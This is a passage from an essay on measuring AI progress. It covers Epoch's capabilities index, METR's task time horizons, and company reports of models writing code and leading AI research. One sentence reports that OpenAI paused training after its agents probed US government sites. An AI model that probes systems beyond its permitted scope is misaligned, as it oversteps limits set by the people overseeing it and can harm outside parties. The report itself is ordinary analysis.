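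The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, which evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The table combines figures published by Epoch, METR and Anthropic.

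| Model | Date | Epoch index | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluated) | | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score on the index has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024, at around 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 16 points a year. So the index sped up once and has risen at a fairly steady pace since. It has no meaningful doubling time, because its zero point is arbitrary. A steady rise in points could also hide acceleration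 in what the models can do.

The time horizons METR measures for AI models are growing exponentially or faster. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that they had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The trend would converge on a date only if the doubling time kept shrinking.

Later estimates don't show the doubling time continuing to shrink. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) puts the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and Anthropic puts it at roughly four months. These estimates use different data and success rates, so they don't prove a slowdown since the 89-day figure.

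METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower bound, and the horizons can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after early 2026. METR would need longer tasks to measure longer horizons, and people would have to spend days or weeks completing each task to time it.

### AI doing AI research

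AI companies already use their models to develop the next ones, which could restart the feedback between output and invention that falling birth rates broke. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision. The figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent.

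OpenAI (2026) says in *Research acceleration* that it now has an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) looked at OpenAI's results on real research tasks and found them flat.

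An outside test suggests that AI agents are further along in engineering than in research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalise from, but they show why the share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of discoveries.

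The Epoch index shows no clear effect from this automation so far. It rose by 14 to 16 points a year both before and during the months when Claude's reported share of leadership grew from almost nothing to a quarter. The effect may be delayed, since research done in August goes into models released later. Meanwhile, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that four large technology companies planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern of steady progress from rapidly growing inputs in chips, although much of the AI money pays for running services rather than for research.

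Companies can also slow down deliberately. The Associated Press (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after its agents probed US government sites. Slower AI progress in late 2026 could therefore reflect caution as well as harder problems.

### What a record made at the time can show

GPT-4's score stays in the data even when people lose interest in it, so forgetting can't explain the rise in these AI series. The series do have other weaknesses, because researchers choose tests that current models can't yet pass but soon might, and they sometimes have to correct the results, as METR did.

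The series also cover only one field over a few years, a span shorter than the margin of error on many dates in a milestone list. They don't count events of world-historical importance, so six doublings of METR's time horizon aren't equivalent to six revolutions on the scale of printing. Rapid progress in AI around 2015 and 2020 doesn't settle whether Schmidhuber's due dates belong on his list.

To speed up history more broadly, AI would have to make a difference outside its own benchmarks. Early evidence from software suggests that much of a gain in coding can be lost before it reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity*).
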